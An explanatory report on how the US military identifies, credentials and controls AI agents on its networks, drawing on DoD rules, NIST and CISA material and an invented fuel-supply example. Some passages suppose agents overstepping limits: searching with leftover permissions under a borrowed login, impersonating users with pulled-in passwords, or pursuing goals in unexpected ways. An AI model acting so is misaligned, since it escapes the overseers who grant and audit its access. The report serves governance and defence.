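# Identity and access management for AI agents on military networks

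## What are AI agents doing on military networks, and why do they need identities?

Identity and access management is the part of computer security that identifies who or what is using a network and controls what each user may do there. Armed forces designed their systems for people. A soldier or civilian employee puts a smart card into a reader, types a PIN and gets the access that goes with the job. The same networks now also have AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. Agents read files, query databases and call other programs at any hour and in large numbers, but they don't have smart cards to identify them.

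Agent Network is one of the most ambitious agent projects at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War. The department unveiled it on June 25, 2026, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. The official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The main contractors are Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The project aims to embed agents in command systems such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining military data, according to Federal News Network's *AI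 & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. That assurance doesn't cover which findings the agents pass on and which they drop. Even if commanders make every targeting decision, the agents still need standing permission to read the intelligence systems they scan around the clock.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reported two kinds of doubts from outsiders. Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, had argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token, the word fragment in which it reads and writes, and that it will make things up on tasks that need more. An agent can partly get around this limit by working through more steps or by passing a calculation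 to ordinary software, so the argument applies most strongly when someone wants a fast answer to a hard question, which is roughly what Agent Network promises.

The other doubt is about control. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and the article describes governing all of them as nearly impossible. This worry is largely about identity, because nobody can limit an agent, log its actions or find its owner without first telling it apart from everything else on the network.

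### What is in use and what is only planned

Most of the agents that defense staff have built do office work. In March 2026, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, added Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds agents from plain-language descriptions. By mid-April, users had made more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one use by one person, so this averages about eleven uses per agent. Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which a human should review.

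Other counts are hard to reconcile with that one. In May, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told Congress of "over 60,000" deployed agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page sponsored by Google, puts the total above half a million. Part of the gap may be agents that were built but not deployed. We can't tell from these figures how many agents are still running, which anyone who wanted to give each one an accountable owner would first need to find out.

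Logistics staff have used AI tools in wartime. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, in Operation Epic Fury, US Transportation Command put data scientists on its operations floor. They made about 33 apps in two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarized those that might affect basing or overflight. Another took in 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows and gave the commander a summary in about 15 seconds, a job that had previously taken four or five people hours. The command's AI chief calls the tools "bots". Whether all of them are agents is debatable, since they mostly gather and summarize information, but the tools still needed access to a great deal of operational data.

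Army Cyber Command has gone further, because its agents work on the network itself. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in August that 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" search the department's network every day (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). That number may include human teams as well as agents. In October he said that the agents train in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and move into the Army's part of the network over time, while people check their work (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). He said that none had strayed and that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator". He also expects to loosen the limits as the agents improve, and to do that safely, the command has to know which permissions each agent has earned.

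Other projects were still plans when officials or reporters described them. The Army was about to choose two companies for Project Griffin, a set of agents to defend its networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on Army Cyber Command documents, reports that the command has also approached contractors about ECHOTRIBBLE, a platform for agents that would enter an adversary's computer systems and disable or delete what they find there. Agent Network is closer to these plans than to the tools in daily use. When the department announced it, it promised testing throughout "development and fielding" and gave no count of agents or users.

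### Three networks

The department separates its networks by the sensitivity of the information they carry. NIPRNet is for unclassified work, including sensitive material. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and much operational planning happens there. A deputy director of the department's network agency said, "The 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*). JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. Data passes between networks only through controlled gateways.

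Credentials are also divided by network. People use the Common Access Card on the unclassified network and a different smart card, the SIPRNet token, on the Secret network. Access to NIPRNet therefore doesn't give an agent access to SIPRNet, and an agent that works on both would need an identity on each. The GenAI.mil agents are approved only for unclassified tasks, but in May 2026 the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to use their services in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

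### Identities, credentials and keys

A digital identity is a record that identifies one user of a system and lists facts such as the user's unit, role and clearance. In security engineering, a principal is any person or software that a system can identify and grant permissions to. A credential is a digital object that a principal uses to show who it is or what it may do. Authentication is the check that a principal is who or what it claims to be. Authorization is the separate decision whether that principal may perform a given action. For example, a system may authenticate a supply clerk but not authorize the clerk to read an intelligence file.

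A password is a weak credential because the user has to reveal it to use it. Military networks prefer key pairs. A computer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder creates digital signatures with the private key, and others check them with the public key. Deriving the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. To authenticate a caller, a service can send it a new random number to sign. If the returned signature matches the public key, the caller holds the private key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next random number will be different.

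This proves that the caller holds a key but doesn't identify the caller by name. A certificate supplies the name through a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular principal. A service that trusts the authority can trust the link between key and name even if the caller has never connected to it before. The authorities, rules and software that issue, check and revoke certificates make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI. The Pentagon began its own PKI in 1998, and by the time of the Department of Defense's *Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Strategy* (2020), it served about 4.5 million people and many devices.

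A certificate identifies its holder and usually lasts a long time. For particular jobs, systems often use an access token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may do, at which service and until when. (The SIPRNet token is a physical card, not an access token.) Many access tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one can do whatever it allows until it expires.

ICAM (identity, credential and access management) is the US government's term for the whole process, from creating an identity to deciding on each request. It has always covered more than people. In its 2020 strategy, the department set out to know "who and what" is on its networks, and it calls anything non-human that has a digital identity a non-person entity. The term includes servers, routers and agents. One of the strategy's examples, a back-end system that collects data for a logged-in user as "a surrogate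 for a person", is close to an agent. But that system runs the query its programmers wrote, while an agent chooses its own queries, which makes it harder to say in advance what the agent will need. The existing formal rules for non-person entities also apply to agents.

The strategy also treats ICAM as groundwork for zero trust, a security design that checks each request and trusts nothing merely for being inside the network. Older designs focused mostly on defending the network's perimeter. Under zero trust, a request from an agent on an internal server gets the same scrutiny as one from outside, but there is little to check if the request doesn't carry the agent's own identity.

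### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The easiest way to deploy an agent is to let it use its owner's login. The agent can then never access more than its owner can, and administrators have nothing new to set up. This may do little harm when the agent is drafting a memo while its user watches.

When an agent uses an officer's login, the log does not show which of them acted. The department had trouble tying activity to users even before agents arrived. According to the 2020 strategy, thousands of applications kept their own audit records, and where system owners issued credentials locally, analysts could not link activity to a specific user even if they had the records. Borrowed logins would create the same uncertainty in systems whose records had been good. They would also make a common test for stolen accounts unreliable. The test looks for one user active in two distant places, and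 an officer at a desk and an agent in a data center would fit that pattern.

A login also carries far more access than any one task requires. The strategy describes overworked administrators and manual processes under which an authorization stays in place until someone removes it. So an officer may still hold permissions from two postings ago. Most people never think of using them, but an agent told to search everything within reach might well do so.

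Stopping the agent is also awkward, because disabling the login cuts off the officer as well as the software. Shared accounts make this worse. Disabling one stops every agent that uses it, and investigators can't tell which agent caused the problem. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's summary of a post by two staff members at the US standards institute NIST, lists shared credentials among the old weaknesses that agents will worsen. It adds that an agent may pull a user's password into its working conversation to impersonate that user. The password is then in text that the model reads and other software may store.

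Agents that many people use raise another problem. Staff can share what they build in Agent Designer with their teams, and a popular agent may serve thousands of users a week. If the agent ran under its builder's login, every user would have the builder's access. If it ran under each user's login, its access would change from one session to the next, and an investigator would have to search thousands of people's records to find out what it had done.

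Civilian authorities see the problem similarly. In February 2026 NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), for a possible demonstration project. Its topics include telling agents apart from human users and linking each agent to the user behind it, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The project would focus on agents in organizations that control both the agents and the systems they use, as the military usually does. In May the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents. The risks CISA (2026) named include accountability gaps and privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains more access than anyone meant to give it.

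Giving an agent its own identity lets an administrator restrict or cut off its access without affecting anyone else's. It doesn't make the agent trustworthy, and it can add a target, since an attacker who takes over the agent gets its access. An Army official quoted by DefenseScoop worried that vulnerable agents would leave the service more exposed.

### An invented example: fuel for Site B

In a hypothetical example, Captain Ortiz, a brigade's supply officer, is the sponsor of a planning agent on the Secret network, meaning that she is recorded as the person answerable for its identity and access. The agent's task is to keep three forward sites supplied with diesel and spare parts for the next 72 hours. It reads the stock database and the sites' daily consumption reports, works out what each site will run short of, and drafts supply orders for Ortiz to approve. It does not need personnel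 files or intelligence reports, though Ortiz can open some of both.

On Tuesday evening, the planning agent calculates that Site B will run out of diesel on Thursday morning. A transport battalion is responsible for moving fuel, and it has its own agent under a different sponsor, Lieutenant Shaw. The transport agent can look up vehicles, compare routes and reserve trucks. The planning agent assigns it to plan a delivery of 30,000 liters of diesel to Site B by 06:00 on Thursday, using no more than four tankers. Ortiz has approved reservations of that size in advance, but she must still approve sending the trucks out. The transport agent needs the load, destination and deadline, but it should not see the brigade's stock levels, because an enemy could use them to work out how long each site would hold out.

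At 02:14 on Wednesday, the vehicle-booking service receives a request for four tankers. If Captain Ortiz had given the planning agent her login, and it had passed the login on to the transport agent, the log would show that Ortiz reserved the tankers. The entry would look the same whether the request came from her, either agent, or an intruder with a copy of her credentials. With separate identities, the booking service could check that the caller is the transport agent, that the planning agent assigned the job on Ortiz's authority, and that four tankers is within the limit she set.

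## How does an agent's identity differ from a person's?

In the fuel example, the booking service could tell Captain Ortiz from the agents working for her because each had its own identity. The department's long-established procedure for giving Ortiz hers relies on her having a body, a personnel file and a job she holds for a couple of years, and an agent has none of these.

### How a service member gets an identity

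Ortiz logs in to the unclassified network with a Common Access Card. In its manual on identity cards, DoD (2014) requires every applicant to have a sponsor who confirms that the person needs a card. Sponsorship is close to automatic for an officer, because the Army's personnel system sends her record to the department's central database of people. Contractors have to find a sponsor to start the process, according to DoD's *Getting Your Common Access Card (CAC)*.

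Before Ortiz gets her first card, the FBI must check her fingerprints and find nothing disqualifying, and her organization must request a wider background investigation. She then takes two original identity documents, including at least one government photo ID, to an issuing office. An official inspects the documents, photographs her and scans two of her fingers. When she renews the card or forgets her PIN, staff compare her fingerprints with the stored ones. The card and its certificates expire together after at most three years.

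Ortiz also has a ten-digit DoD ID number. It is tied to the person rather than to a role and stays the same for life, according to the Military Health System's *Beneficiary Identification* (2021). Each role has its own card, so a reservist who also works for a defense contractor gets two and should use the one that fits the work they are doing.

An October 2025 memo (DoD, 2025) makes a certificate from an approved PKI, whatever device holds it, the primary way for people to authenticate to unclassified and Secret networks. Federal News Network's *DoD memo’s use cases clarify mission impact of new policies on PKI*, published in February 2026, presented this as the end of a long debate over whether the card or the credential on it mattered. The article quotes two engineers at Yubico, who have an interest in that reading because their company sells hardware keys that compete with the card. But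 the memo's wording supports them, listing the card as one of several approved ways to carry a PKI credential.

Where PKI isn't feasible, the memo allows alternatives such as a passkey, which is a key pair stored on a phone or a USB device. If Ortiz uses her card to enroll a passkey, the issuer has to link the two. If she loses the card, the issuer suspends the passkey, and if the department fires her, it revokes the passkey immediately. She can't use the passkey to enroll another one, so every credential is at most one step removed from a card that an official handed to a person.

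### Access to particular systems

The card proves who Ortiz is but doesn't give her access to the fuel database. For that she has traditionally needed DD Form 2875, DoD's *System Authorization Access Request (SAAR)*. She fills in her part, her supervisor confirms that she needs the access, and a security manager checks her clearance, according to a description on OMB.report. She often needs a separate form for each system. An older edition of the form has boxes for citizenship, security training and "designation of person". The process could take several weeks to several months, according to *Automated system authorization access requests increase efficiency*, an article by DISA, the department's network agency, about an earlier attempt to automate it.

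The department is now replacing the form with software. *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026), an announcement from the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO), promises access within hours. The DoW CIO's *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (August 2026) gives the details. A new hire or transfer in a personnel system can start the process. The software looks up the person's clearance, citizenship, training and current post, and stops the request if, say, the training has expired. For low-risk systems, it grants access to anyone who meets conditions the system's owner set in advance. Riskier requests normally go to a human. The department plans to finish the transition by September 30, 2027, with exceptions for systems that can't connect.

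The guide is organized around joining, moving and leaving. When Ortiz changes posts, the software should adjust her access, though for now it may only alert someone to review it. When she leaves the service, administrators must disable her accounts within 24 hours of the official notice, not "instantly" as the February announcement said. Her organization must also take back her card.

This last stage has often gone wrong. The DoD Inspector General's *Controls Over the Contractor Common Access Card Life Cycle* (2008) found that officials did not consistently revoke or recover contractors' cards. At the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency, auditors looked at 137,375 cardholders who left between fiscal years 2018 and 2021. The agency revoked only 51 percent of their cards within the recommended 18 hours and may never have revoked another 27 percent, about 37,000 cards, according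 to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*. The human system is therefore an imperfect standard for agents, but in each of these cases a person had left, and the auditors could find out who and when.

### The same stages for an agent

**Proof of identity.** The planning agent has no face or fingerprints to compare with a stored record. An official can check who built it, which files it consists of and which machine it runs on. A computer can reduce those files to a hash, a short number that changes if anything in them changes. The hash helps identify the agent, much as a fingerprint helps identify a person, but every exact copy of the agent has the same hash. Enrollment covers how an issuer gathers and checks this evidence.

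Agents have no direct equivalent of the background check either. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide by a working group of government and industry specialists, describes a hypothetical digital credential that reads "This agent has Secret clearance". A person gets a clearance after investigators examine her past. For an agent, the phrase would have to mean something else, perhaps that someone tested the software and approved it for the Secret network. Giving the agent Ortiz's clearance wouldn't solve this, because her record is no evidence of how the model behaves.

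A smart card keeps its private key on a chip, so only one person can use it at a time. The memo on authentication tries to get the same result for passkeys by banning any that can synchronize between devices and requiring administrators to check every month that synchronization is still off. An agent is easy to copy, and if its key is in a file beside it, whoever copies the machine's disk gets both. A security chip can hold the key instead, but then the key identifies the machine, and several agents on that machine may be able to use it. A PIN adds little protection because an agent can't keep it in its head as a person does and has to store it somewhere, probably near the key. The memo doesn't apply to non-person entities, so agents come under other rules.

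A new lieutenant is entered in a personnel system before getting an account. But the planning agent might start three helper agents, one for each fuel site, and no personnel system would record them. If the network registers helpers automatically, the number of identities depends on how many the agent starts. Those helpers could start helpers of their own, creating the kind of chain that the memo rules out for people's passkeys.

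If a helper runs for 40 seconds, even the new workflow, which takes hours, would grant access long after the helper had finished. If administrators then took the full 24 hours to disable its account, the account would have existed about 2,000 times as long as the helper. The guide covers non-human entities and lists their access as high-risk, which would normally mean human review. A reviewer could realistically approve a type of helper in advance, with limits on what it may do, but not each helper as it starts. The approval then applies to a description, and the network has to check that anything requesting access under it matches that description.

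When Ortiz changes posts, the transfer appears in her records. For an agent, the comparable event might be a new version of the model, an edit to its instructions or a connection to a new tool. Any of these can change what the agent does more than a new post would change Ortiz, while its key and certificate can stay the same.

Austin Clark, a security architect at the Transportation Department, suggested a "register-renew-revoke" cycle for non-human identities in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Cyber Leaders Grapple With Growing Nonhuman Identity Risks*. It fits short-lived software better than the cycle of joining, moving and leaving used for people. But renewing a certificate only extends the expiry date for the same name. Unless the issuer also checks the agent's model, instructions and tools, it may renew the credential of an agent that behaves quite differently from the one somebody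 approved.

An agent can also act differently when nobody has changed it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. A background check doesn't guarantee a person's good conduct either, but the department can discipline an officer or put her on trial, and investigators can ask her afterward what she was thinking. An agent has no legal standing, and it can't recall what happened unless someone saved its working memory. Its sponsor has to answer for its actions, using whatever the logs preserved.

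**Leaving.** An agent that stops running hasn't necessarily left the network, because someone may start it again tomorrow. An agent may also keep running after its sponsor leaves. When Ortiz moves on, the personnel system records her departure, but the planning agent keeps working unless someone has linked its access to her record. Finding and removing such leftover access is part of revocation.

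### How agents differ from service accounts

Most of these difficulties are older than AI agents. A service account is an account that a program uses to log in to other systems. For example, a backup program may use one to copy files every night. Like an agent, a service account has no fingerprints, and the program behind it may run as hundreds of copies that last for seconds, so engineers have experience with identities that multiply and disappear. In one analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite, non-human identities in company systems outnumber human ones by 144 to 1, though that count covers far more than agents.

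A backup program does only what its code specifies, so if it suddenly opens personnel files, security staff can assume something is wrong. They have less experience with software that chooses its own actions.

Agents are harder than people to monitor with alarms that detect unfamiliar behavior. A planning agent told to prevent fuel shortages might suspect that some tankers are out of service and query the maintenance database for the first time. That query could be good work or the first sign of an attack, and the alarm can't distinguish between them.

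When developers update an ordinary program, a reviewer can read the lines that changed. Nobody can tell how a new model will behave by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so the reviewer has to test it, and the tests may miss something important.

An agent that can only read two databases and draft orders may be safer than a badly written program with administrator's rights, but that is because its permissions are narrow, not because its behavior is predictable. Chris Wallace, who runs cybersecurity for a defense health-technology office, told the GovCIO audience that the insider threat used to be "always the human" and no longer is. A backup program could already do damage from inside if someone hijacked it, but an agent could also do damage by pursuing its assigned goal in a way nobody expected.

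### What counts as the same agent?

The department doesn't have to decide whether Captain Ortiz is still the same person after a promotion, but somebody has to decide whether an agent is still the same agent after a change. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identities of a trained model, an agent configured from it, a running process and the authority someone has delegated. In the fuel example, these are the four candidates for what the identity should be attached to.

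| What counts as the agent | When it becomes a new agent | What this means for permissions | What this means for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A developer retrains or replaces the model | All agents built on the model share the same access | The log can't separate the planning agent from the transport agent if both use one model |
| The software version: model, instructions and tools | Anyone changes any of the three | Someone has to approve access again after each change | Investigators can see which version acted, but not which copy |
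| The running instance | Another copy starts | Administrators can stop one copy and leave the rest running | Investigators can trace each copy, but an agent's history is spread over many short-lived names |
| The task | Someone assigns a new job | Access can fit the job and end with it | The log shows what the action was for, but several agents may appear under one task |

The model is too broad to serve as an agent's identity for most purposes. A planning agent and a targeting agent could run on the same model, and they shouldn't have the same access.

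Identifying an agent by its software version requires deciding which changes matter. A hash of the agent's instructions changes with any edit, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or replaces "four tankers" with "forty tankers". If every edit requires a new approval, staff will be tempted to approve edits without checking them. Exempting small edits would require someone to define "small", and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

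Giving each running copy of an agent its own identity produces the most precise log but can undermine limits. Ortiz approved reservations of up to four tankers. If the booking service applies that limit to each identity, ten copies of the transport agent could reserve 40 tankers without any copy exceeding it. To prevent this, the service would have to add up reservations across the whole task.

A task identity makes that easier, and it lets access end with the task, since the permission to book tankers can expire when the fuel arrives. It works less well for spotting an agent that repeats the same mistake across jobs, because each job has a different name in the log.

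It is probably best to record several of these at once. The planning agent would have a lasting name linked to Ortiz, and each log entry would also include the version, the instance and the task. The department identifies people in roughly the same way, with one number for life, a card for each role and separate permissions for each system. This would mean keeping more records, and many organizations don't yet give agents their own identities. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, which are password-like strings that programs use to log in.

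### How often would agents authenticate?

Separate identities also mean more authentication. According to ATARC, 1,000 agents can generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, 148 times the figure for human users. That is 7,400 a day for each agent, or one about every 12 seconds. If the comparison is with 1,000 people, each person would authenticate 50 times a day.

ATARC gives no method or source for the estimate. A caption attributes the comparison to "a single federal agency" without naming it, and the guide doesn't define an authentication event. The definition could greatly change the result. An agent that calls a database every 12 seconds makes 7,200 calls a day. If it authenticates for each call, it comes close to ATARC's rate, but if it reuses an access token that lasts an hour, it authenticates only 24 times a day.

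Real agents also vary a great deal in how often they authenticate. Those that defense staff built on GenAI.mil averaged about eleven sessions each in their first weeks, so they would have had to authenticate thousands of times per session to reach ATARC's rate. An agent that scans intelligence systems continuously might well reach it.

ATARC's estimate of 7.4 million events a day doesn't support its warning that the volume would overwhelm current systems, or its claim that the growth is "exponential, not linear". If each agent produces events at a fixed rate, twice as many agents produce twice as many events. Growth would be faster only if agents kept creating more agents. The estimate averages about 86 events a second, and one ordinary server can check thousands of digital signatures a second. Some older login systems might still struggle, especially if many agents start at once. Human reviewers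 would run out of time much sooner. If one event in 10,000 needed human review, they would have 740 cases a day.

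## What do military rules already require of software that acts as a user?

The Pentagon's main rule on access for software, *Access Management for DoD Information Systems* (DoD Instruction 8520.04), took effect on September 3, 2024, before the department had most of its AI agents. It applies to every part of the department and covers the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, along with weapons systems, contractors' systems that handle the department's data, and commercial clouds. It mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of the AI office's duties and never mentions agents. But paragraph 4.5, about a page long, covers non-person entities (NPEs), and part of it fits agents fairly well.

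The instruction exempts some especially secret programs, nuclear weapons data, and closed research and test networks. The Army's cyber agents train in a sandbox. If that sandbox counts as a closed test network, the instruction would apply to the agents only once they moved onto the live network.

### Connections, devices and users

Paragraph 4.5 has separate rules for fixed connections, for devices and for software that acts as a user.

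Two machines may exchange data under a "static connection agreement" that specifies what each may access. A sensor that sends a depot's fuel level to the stock database every hour could work this way. The system has to enforce the agreement, log the access and watch for unusual behavior.

The rule on devices covers the laptop, phone or server from which a user connects. As well as the user, a system may check the device's type, its location and whether the department manages it.

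Non-person entities (NPEs) "acting as users" are programs that do what a person with an account could do. The instruction's examples are service accounts, monitoring tools and "unattended robotic process automation bots", which use the same screens as a clerk. This category fits AI agents best. A static agreement might be enough for an agent that only reads two databases, but the transport agent in the fuel example does a dispatcher's work, so it acts as a user. The server it runs on may need its own authorization as a device.

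The word "unattended" leaves some doubt about which agents the instruction covers. An attended bot works at a person's desk, in that person's session, and many of the agents on GenAI.mil do something similar. The instruction's examples aren't a complete list, so it may cover those agents, but a unit could argue that the person is the user and the agent is only a tool. That argument is weaker if the agent keeps working after the person has logged off.

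### What an agent must have

Administrators must give software that acts as a user its own identity and account, and a certificate from the department's PKI. The software must not share an identifier with a person, so Captain Ortiz may not lend her login to the planning agent. The agent's account also can't have a 10- or 16-digit number that starts with a digit other than zero, because that would look like a person's number.

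Read literally, the instruction's definition of an NPE leaves a loophole. It defines an NPE as a device, system or process "that is assigned an identifier and issued credentials". An agent that runs on Ortiz's login has no identifier or credentials of its own, so it wouldn't count as an NPE, and the ban on sharing a person's identity wouldn't apply to it. This is almost certainly unintended, but a list of NPEs compiled from issued certificates would still miss the agents that break the rule by using a person's login.

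System owners must authorize software by the same methods they use for people. They can use explicit access, in which someone approves a named account in advance, or dynamic access, in which a rule decides each request from facts about the user. If those facts aren't available for software, the owner must use explicit access for it, even where people get dynamic access. For example, if a database admits Ortiz automatically because of her post and clearance, a human might still have to approve the planning agent by name.

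Other requirements for human users carry over with mixed results:

- **Logs.** Each entry must show who asked for what, when, and whether the system allowed it. Someone must review the logs for suspicious activity at least weekly. An agent that queried a database every 12 seconds would add about 50,000 entries between reviews.
- **Access reviews.** A user who can approve transactions needs a review at least once a year, and an administrator needs one every three months. A supervisor or system manager must state that the user still requires the access for the job. In a year, an agent's developer might replace its model several times.
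- **Service accounts.** Owners must restrict these accounts to a specified time and disable them when they are not in use. That suits a planning agent with a 72-hour task. It does little to limit an agent that scans intelligence systems around the clock.

The instruction also forbids using software to get around separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive transaction. Its example is a user who can both create an invoice and authorize the payment. Suppose the supply system required two people for each fuel order. If the planning agent drafted an order and Ortiz approved it, the log would list two users, but Ortiz would control both steps. To comply, the brigade would need someone else to approve the order or to run the agent.

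### What the instruction leaves out

The instruction doesn't require a named human to answer for each agent. Access by a privileged user, such as an administrator, must be traceable to "a single person or NPE", so the record may identify only the software. But use of an emergency account, which gives a privileged user extra access in a crisis, must be traceable to one person. That seems to rule out an agent using one on its own. For explicit access, the system keeps the names of the people who approved the account, but they may not know what the agent does years later.

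It also doesn't specify when a modified agent needs new approval, whether each running copy needs its own account, or how to log that one agent is working for another.

Searches found no published amendment that adds rules for agents to the instruction. The August 2026 workflow guide does classify non-human access as high-risk. The department may also have rules it hasn't released. According to MeriTalk, it issued a memo on identity management in November 2024 but didn't make it public until a year later.

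### Who is responsible

The instruction divides the work among several offices, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's electronic intelligence and code-making agency. In the table below, attributes are the recorded facts about a user that access decisions depend on.

| Office | Duty under the instruction | What this means for the planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information officer | Sets standards for attributes and issues guidance | Decides what an agent's record should contain |
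| DISA | Runs the department-wide identity services, including those for NPEs' attributes | Makes the agent's record available to other systems |
| NSA | Sets cryptographic requirements for national security systems and helps DISA write security guides | Decides which kinds of keys the agent may use on the Secret network |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Sets standards for labeling data and for adopting AI | Decides how to label stock levels so that software can apply access rules |
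| Owner of the data | Sets the conditions for access and reviews them every year | Decides whether agents may read the stock database |
| System owner | Enforces those conditions and keeps the logs | Opens and closes the agent's account |

The department's personnel chief is the designated lead for people's identities, but the instruction names no equivalent lead for non-person entities. DISA runs the services that hold their attributes, which is a narrower job than deciding which agents should exist and who is responsible for them. In practice, much of that decision falls to system owners, who may each see only the part of an agent's work that involves their own system.

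### The reference design

The Department of Defense's chief information officer also maintains the older *DoD Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management (ICAM) Reference Design* (2020), which deals with agents more directly. It lists "artificial intelligence tools" as an example of non-person entities and groups them with processes that another system starts for a specific purpose and that may not last long.

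Under the design, every NPE must have a sponsor, directly or through a chain, and its record should identify that sponsor. A process that another system starts should also carry the identity of its creator and a unique identifier for each instance. If the planning agent started a helper for Site B, the helper's record would point to the planning agent, whose record would point to Ortiz. The design therefore settles who is accountable and whether copies need separate identities, which the 2024 instruction leaves open.

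The sponsor may be an organization, in which case the agent doesn't lose its sponsor when Ortiz changes posts. But if the sponsor is "the supply section", nobody in particular may feel responsible for checking on the agent. The design has less force than the instruction because it is "not intended to mandate specific technologies, processes, or procedures". The Department of War still listed the design among its current identity documents in July 2026.

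In 2020 the department was far from able to carry out its own design. An appendix to the design assigns codes to 30 types of people, from academy students to Medal of Honor recipients, but the matching appendix for non-person entities (NPEs) reads "Reserved for future version". The department had no central way to register or name NPEs, no agreed set of attributes for them, and no plans for a central repository that could manage both people and NPEs.

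The largest gap was in handling short-lived software. In one of the design's use cases, a cloud application starts 10,000 copies of a program to process data after a real-world event and shuts them down three days later. Each copy needs five key pairs, so the application would have to obtain 50,000 certificates. The department had no automated interface for requesting them, and no process for checking where such software came from or for granting it access.

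Some of these gaps have probably narrowed. The 2024 instruction refers to a portal that issues certificates to NPEs, and it makes DISA responsible for managing their attributes. But it also includes the fallback for systems where those attributes aren't available, so the problem was apparently expected to last.

### Counting the users

The zero trust guidelines that NSA began publishing in January 2026 start with an inventory of users. Each part of the department should extract the accounts from all its login systems, put them in a common format, mark the privileged ones and compare the list with activity logs. The system should then deny access to anyone who isn't on the list. These steps are recommendations, but they are based on the department's zero trust framework, which sets the outcomes.

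The framework's description of this activity covers both people and NPEs, but NSA's detailed steps refer almost entirely to "Users/Person Entities". In NSA's example, an attacker tries to log in as a contractor who recently lost their job. In a later activity on permissions, the suggested attributes for privileged users are username, role, department and contact information. For an agent, the sponsor, the model version and the system that started it would be more useful.

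A unit that followed these steps closely might compile a complete list of its people and leave out its agents. Blocking everyone not on the list would stop the agents from working, so the unit would more likely make exceptions for them, and an intruder's software could hide among those exceptions. NSA also wants units to inventory their applications. That inventory may include the agents, but an entry for a program doesn't necessarily show how many identities it runs under or what each may access.

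### An identity system due for replacement

The department wants most systems to use one central identity service so that it can apply its rules consistently. The Department of Defense memo *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (August 2025) puts DISA in charge of that service for the Secret network. The military services and agencies must connect their systems to it by September 2027 or request an exception. They may keep their own identity tools only for tactical needs that the central service can't meet. The memo never mentions NPEs. It relies on the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps the department's records on people, for identity checks and credentials.

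Fifteen months later, DISA went looking for a replacement. On November 6, 2026, it invited companies to propose a prototype for a new identity system, as reported by Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. The new system would run in commercial clouds at Impact Levels 5 and 6, the department's security categories for sensitive unclassified data and for Secret data. DISA listed several defects in the current one, and most of them would be worse for agents than for people:

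- **Fragmented directories.** The department keeps its identity records in many separate places. This makes it harder to compile a single list of agents, or to notice that one agent has accounts in several places.
- **Slow connections between services.** A hub that lets users reach systems outside their own service causes "severe latency". DISA gave no figures. If each check took two seconds, a person who logged in a few times a day would barely notice, but an agent that needed 7,200 checks a day would spend four hours waiting.
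- **Outdated authorization.** The system can't evaluate users' attributes at the time of a request. Owners therefore have to rely more on accounts that someone approved in advance, which is slow for software that may run for less than a minute.
- **Poor separation of roles.** Some workflows violate the department's rules on financial controls. Agents would add more identities to a system that already has trouble keeping incompatible duties apart.

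The hub is fairly new. In planning papers for the November 2024 memo, the Department of Defense described it as one of two items on the "critical path" that needed funding.

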